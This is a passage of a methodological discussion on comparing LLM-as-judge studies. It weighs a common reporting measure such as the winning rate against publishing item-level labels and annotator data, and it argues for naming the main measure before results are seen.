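Readers can't compare studies if each one reports the figures that suit its own purpose. Researchers may also choose the measure that makes their judge look best. Agreeing to report a common measure, such as the winning rate ω, would avoid both problems. A rough measure that everyone reports might be more useful than many precise ones that are each used by a single project.

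The worry about flattering choices is justified, but using the same formula mostly wouldn't make studies comparable. For the same LLM, ω changes with the margin and the sample, ρ changes with how common ties are, and mixed-panel agreement changes with the dataset. The studies would also have to share their items and annotators.

Gera and colleagues used a common measure for one purpose, ranking. They had all 48 judges score the same answers, then ordered the judges by a single figure, the correlation with the human ranking. This is a good case for a common measure within each use. But the correlation doesn't help someone choose a judge for estimating rates, because the judges that exaggerated gaps did well on it.

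Publishing the labels would make studies easier to compare than using the same measure would. Gera and colleagues released their 1.5 million scores, so anyone can recompute the results differently. A study of annotators could likewise publish the LLM's label and every person's label for each item, the system that wrote the answer and, where privacy allows, the groups the annotators belong to. Readers could then compute ω with a margin they chose, or the error rates, or the results for one group. The researchers would still need to name their main measure before seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick the most flattering one.
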